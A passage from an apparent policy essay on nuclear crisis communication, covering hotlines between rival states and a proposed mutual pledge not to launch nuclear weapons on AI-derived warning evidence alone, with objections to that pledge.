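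### Hotlines for checking a report

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, and each side wrote in its own language. Both choices suit an era of deepfakes and machine translation, because a digitally signed text is harder to fake than a voice, and the recipient's linguists can check the original wording, such as whether the sender wrote "might" or "will".

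Calling a rival is most useful when the rival can offer evidence as well as a denial. Before sending aircraft towards the ship, American commanders could have had officials ask Beijing for the ship's cargo documents or for an inspection at its next port. A smuggler would have more reason to refuse than an innocent owner, because the smuggler would lose the cargo and the owner only a little time. A refusal would not prove guilt, because governments also refuse such requests out of pride, but an inspection could settle the matter, as it did for the *Yinhe* in 1993.

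Once a missile is in the air, there may be time for only one exchange. To be believed, a government that launched by accident can say where the missile came from and where it should land, which the other side can check by radar. The message must also reach the radar crews. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the warning did not reach the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile.

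A rival can abuse a hotline by lying, or by asking for more time while its missiles are on their way. A question about a particular ship also reveals that the caller's side has been watching it. Few governments openly oppose hotlines, but they do not always answer them. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. India and Pakistan used their military hotline in May 2025, when senior officers agreed to stop fighting.

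### A shared rule on AI-derived warning

Two states could also adopt the internal rule as a promise to each other not to use nuclear weapons on AI-derived evidence alone. This promise would be narrower than one of "human control" but much clearer about intelligence. It would apply even if a president personally approved a launch after reading a false report.

A rival can partly check whether a state is able to keep this promise. Large warning radars are visible from space, and other countries can track the satellites that watch for launches. If a state has only one kind of sensor and has replaced its older software with a trained classifier, it probably has no other way to confirm an alarm. But having the right equipment does not prove that officers will wait for confirmation. A state could also evade the promise by calling its classifier "decision support" or by counting a duty officer's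 hurried agreement as independent evidence. The promise would therefore need a tight definition of AI-derived evidence.

Critics may object that an attacker who knew the rule would know what to destroy. If the attacker jammed the radars, the defender might hesitate while the missiles approached. The rule would still allow retaliation after the first explosion, and a physical attack on the radars would be evidence not produced by an AI system. Neither answer would satisfy a state that expects to lose most of its missiles in the first strike. Pakistan, whose officials may have less than a minute to judge an incoming missile, would find the rule especially hard to accept.

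Saltini and Pan would object for a different reason. They think fixed rules of this kind create a false sense of security. Infrared and radar evidence can both be wrong, and a rule about AI would not prevent a launch based on two human mistakes.

States without a second sensor might accept the rule more readily if others shared warning data with them. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would sit together and exchange data on missile launches, but it never opened.
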